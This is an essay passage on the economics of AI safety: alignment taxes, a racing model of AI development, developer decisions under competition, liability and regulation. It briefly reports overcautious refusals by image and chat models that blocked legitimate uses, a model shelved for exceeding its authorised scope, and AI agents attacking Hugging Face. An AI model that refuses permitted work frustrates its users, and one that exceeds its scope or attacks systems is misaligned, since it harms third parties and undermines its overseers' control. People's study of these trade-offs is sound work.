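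Quality matters more than price. The leading model on OpenRouter typically kept its position for only a few months, and the ten most used models in late 2025 had held only 20% of the market four months earlier. In a newer version of the study, quoted in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median ability score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025 as buyers used falling prices to upgrade. A design that raises the price by 10% is therefore commercially safer than one that makes the answers 10% worse.

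Even so, many buyers do not want the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that programmers used models close to the frontier, while translation and role-play ran on much weaker ones. A planner that trailed by six months could still be good enough to write replies about late parcels, though price competition is also strongest in markets where weaker models are enough. In a pricing model from the Toulouse School of Economics, users with little at stake move to cheap open models, while users with a lot at stake stay with expensive ones. Agents with an explicit objective would sell best to users with a lot at stake, if those users value being able to read the objective.

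Some penalties make a product less useful rather than more expensive. Leike mentions DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that blocked some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and more users, though he notes that they differed in other ways too. The complaints about Claude Fable 5's refusals suggest the same kind of penalty.

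A developer that uses a system only for its own research faces none of this. Leike estimates that if automated safety research for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% tax raises that share to only 11%. He thinks tax factors of 10 or even 100 could be acceptable for such research. An explicit objective that is far too expensive for customer service might still be practical for checking the next model.

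### A race to be first

Customers can buy from several companies at once, but some people expect advanced AI to reward only the first developer to build it. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model such a contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

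Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth slightly less than s − Δ to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e). It prefers to lose if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.05, the chance of disaster rises to 90%. When e is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. When enmity is lower, it can choose a safety level higher than its lead, because the other team would rather lose to a careful rival than win recklessly.

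The paper predicts that more teams and more enmity increase the danger. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and e is 1. With two teams, the leader is on average a third ahead, and the chance of disaster is 67%. With five, the leader is on average only a sixth ahead, and the chance is 83%. Knowing the teams' capabilities also increases the danger, which the researchers call surprising. If neither of two teams knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. A team that learns its rival is close behind lowers its safety accordingly.

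The model predicts that a leader will accept a performance penalty from using an explicit objective only while it has some lead to give up. This assumes that an explicit objective reduces the risk of disaster and slows development, and neither is certain. The model also assumes that one winner takes the entire prize, whereas the leading language model changes every few months and the others keep selling. It fits Kokotajlo's case in which one project gains a decisive advantage reasonably well, but it fits the market for parcel robots poorly.

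### What developers did under pressure

Anthropic's conduct in early 2026 seems to fit the model's prediction. In February it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, and dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which in the model's terms makes s depend on Δ.

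In September, by contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The delay set OpenAI back against its rivals. It may also have been good business, because few companies want to hand their systems to an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

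Both decisions were about when to develop or release a model, not whether to put the objective in the weights or keep it separate, so they are only indirect evidence about architecture. At most, they show how much delay a developer will accept for safety. With g between 5 and 10, a three-month delay is equivalent to a cost penalty of 50% to 78%. But a company that postpones one release can catch up with the next, whereas a more expensive design delays every release by the same amount.

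### Liability, regulation and buyers who need proof

Competition penalises an explicit objective less if the objective saves its owner money elsewhere. Suppose a planner adds 5%, or 20 cents, to the cost of a $4 delivery. It pays for itself if it prevents one $200,000 injury claim per million deliveries. A company will consider that trade if it bears the full cost of its accidents, but not if it can leave the cost with the injured pedestrian.

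The law may also make unreadable systems more expensive to defend. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to presume a defect when the injured person shows that a defect is likely and that the product's technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. That difficulty is easier to show for an end-to-end policy than for a written score. But a written score can also be used as evidence against the company. A jury might be more lenient toward a company whose network misjudged a crowd than toward one that valued a second of a pedestrian's safety at 0.02 parcels.

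Regulation can remove the competitive problem by imposing the same penalty on everyone. Leike notes that companies in a competitive market cannot accept a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces universal standards. If every delivery robot in a city must use a planner that costs 30% more, no operator loses customers to a rival with a cheaper planner, though all may sell fewer deliveries.

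However, the rule would have to require the component itself, and existing laws seldom do. The EU's AI Act will require systems it classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. A company could probably comply with documentation, logs and a checker. Since the penalty can be about 1% for a checker and much larger for a planner, a general duty like this favours checkers.

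Audits would favour readable parts more strongly, because testing a trained policy thoroughly takes many trips. To show with 95% confidence that a robot breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 trips, an auditor needs about 30,000 trips without a violation, and has to repeat them after each retraining. If the rule is written into a checker, she can read it once and test it on chosen cases, but she still has to test whether the robot recognises people. She also saves less work with learned cost functions and reward models, which she can replace but not read.

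Buyers can create the same incentive without a law. A hospital that lets robots into its corridors might insist on a limit it can inspect and pay 5% more for it. Such buyers already exist for verified compilers and encryption software. They are a small share of customers, so they can keep a design in use without making it the standard.

### Designs that pay for themselves

A design doesn't need such help if it performs better than its rivals. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that safety researchers should look for techniques of this kind. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. Even developers with little interest in safety adopted RLHF, because customers preferred the resulting models. The post quotes Anthropic's 2022 finding that this training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with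 fewer than about 10 billion weights.

A commenter objected that the technique combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness. If developers told the human judges to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, the model would probably become more useful still, so the harmlessness training reduces usefulness even though the combination is commercially successful. Another commenter added that a technique can make AI more useful on average without making a safe system easier to build than a dangerous one.

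RLHF's gain comes from a reward model used in training, so it gives companies a reason to build explicit objectives but not to keep them at run time. The better evidence for run-time objectives comes from situations that training did not cover. For example, Romero and colleagues' drone planner coped with strong gusts far better than a plain network did, but took much longer to make each decision. Where conditions change often, a buyer may choose the planner for its reliability and get its readable parts as well.

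Competition can also push a company to lower a penalty in its agent's objective. The delivery robot delivers two fewer parcels an hour because it is penalized for getting close to people. An end-to-end robot trained on the same score would lose the same two parcels, so the loss comes from the caution and not from the design. But a manager who wants those parcels back has to pay to retrain an end-to-end robot, whereas she can lower a planner's penalty within hours. A readable objective therefore makes it easier for a company to give in to competitive pressure, though it also makes the change easier to see.
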